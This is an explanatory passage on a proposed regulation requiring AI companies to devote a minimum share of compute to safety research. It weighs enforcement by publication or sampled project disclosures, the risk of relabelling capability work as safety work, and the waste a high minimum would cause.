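A company that must spend a quarter of its compute on safety has an incentive to label other work as safety research, and it may be able to do so without lying. In 2023 Anthropic described a long-running debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was "really" safety research, since it also made models more valuable. Anthropic argued that it was, because later safety methods built on it. The argument is fair, but a regulator who accepted it would let companies count a good deal of ordinary product development as safety research.

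The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of all work done on the safety compute, along with nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator would then only need to check that the company has published the work, which is much easier than judging whether the work counts as safety research.

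Publication would probably stop a company from hiding its most valuable capability research in the safety share. It would also make some safety research worse, because companies would avoid testing their newest models and code for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, but is unsure how best to handle this. Published safety work would still advance capability somewhat. In modelling its 25% minimum, the group assumes that this work advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the 5% that companies have left for capability research. Publication also would not stop a company from relabelling a product safeguard as long-horizon research.

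Dean and Larsen rely on disclosure, and suggest a report every two weeks with an estimated error rate and the 30 or so project descriptions mentioned earlier. Projects would be sampled at random in proportion to their compute, so a large mislabelled project is more likely to appear than a small one. If mislabelled work used 5% of the compute reported as non-capability research, 30 draws would have about a 21% chance of missing it, and four reports in a row would have about a 0.2% chance. This works only if readers can recognise capability research from its description. Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the problems that worry them most, and say that it can happen without deliberate deception.

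The other main objection is waste. In Dean and Larsen's example without a slowdown, 4% of compute goes to research that does little for capability. Raising that to 25% would take more than six times as much compute, and the company couldn't quickly hire six times as many good researchers. Each extra unit of compute would probably also achieve less. If every doubling of compute brings the same gain, going from 12.5% to 25% achieves no more than going from 4% to 8%, but uses about three times as much extra compute. A company might use up the extra compute on large, easy experiments that nobody needs.

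Some waste is tolerable if the neglected research is as valuable as its supporters think. If half the money for the theoretical research achieved nothing, its benefit would fall from $5.00 to $2.50 per dollar, still above monitoring's $1.60. But this reply again relies on the 1 in 100,000 estimate, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that figure.

Gan's model provides a more limited answer to the worry that a fixed share will turn out to be wrong. In the model, a regulator who had to choose a constant share before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one who already knew, except when safety work also advances capability, which changes what each share costs. Gan compared only constant shares, so the result doesn't show that a constant share is better than one that changes over time.

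Setting a low initial minimum is the most practical protection against waste. The AI Futures Project chose 5% as a starting point because little would be lost even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. Regulators could then raise the minimum if the published research proved useful. The group would also let companies donate the compute to safety non-profits, so a developer without enough good ideas to use it could pass it to researchers who have ideas but lack compute.
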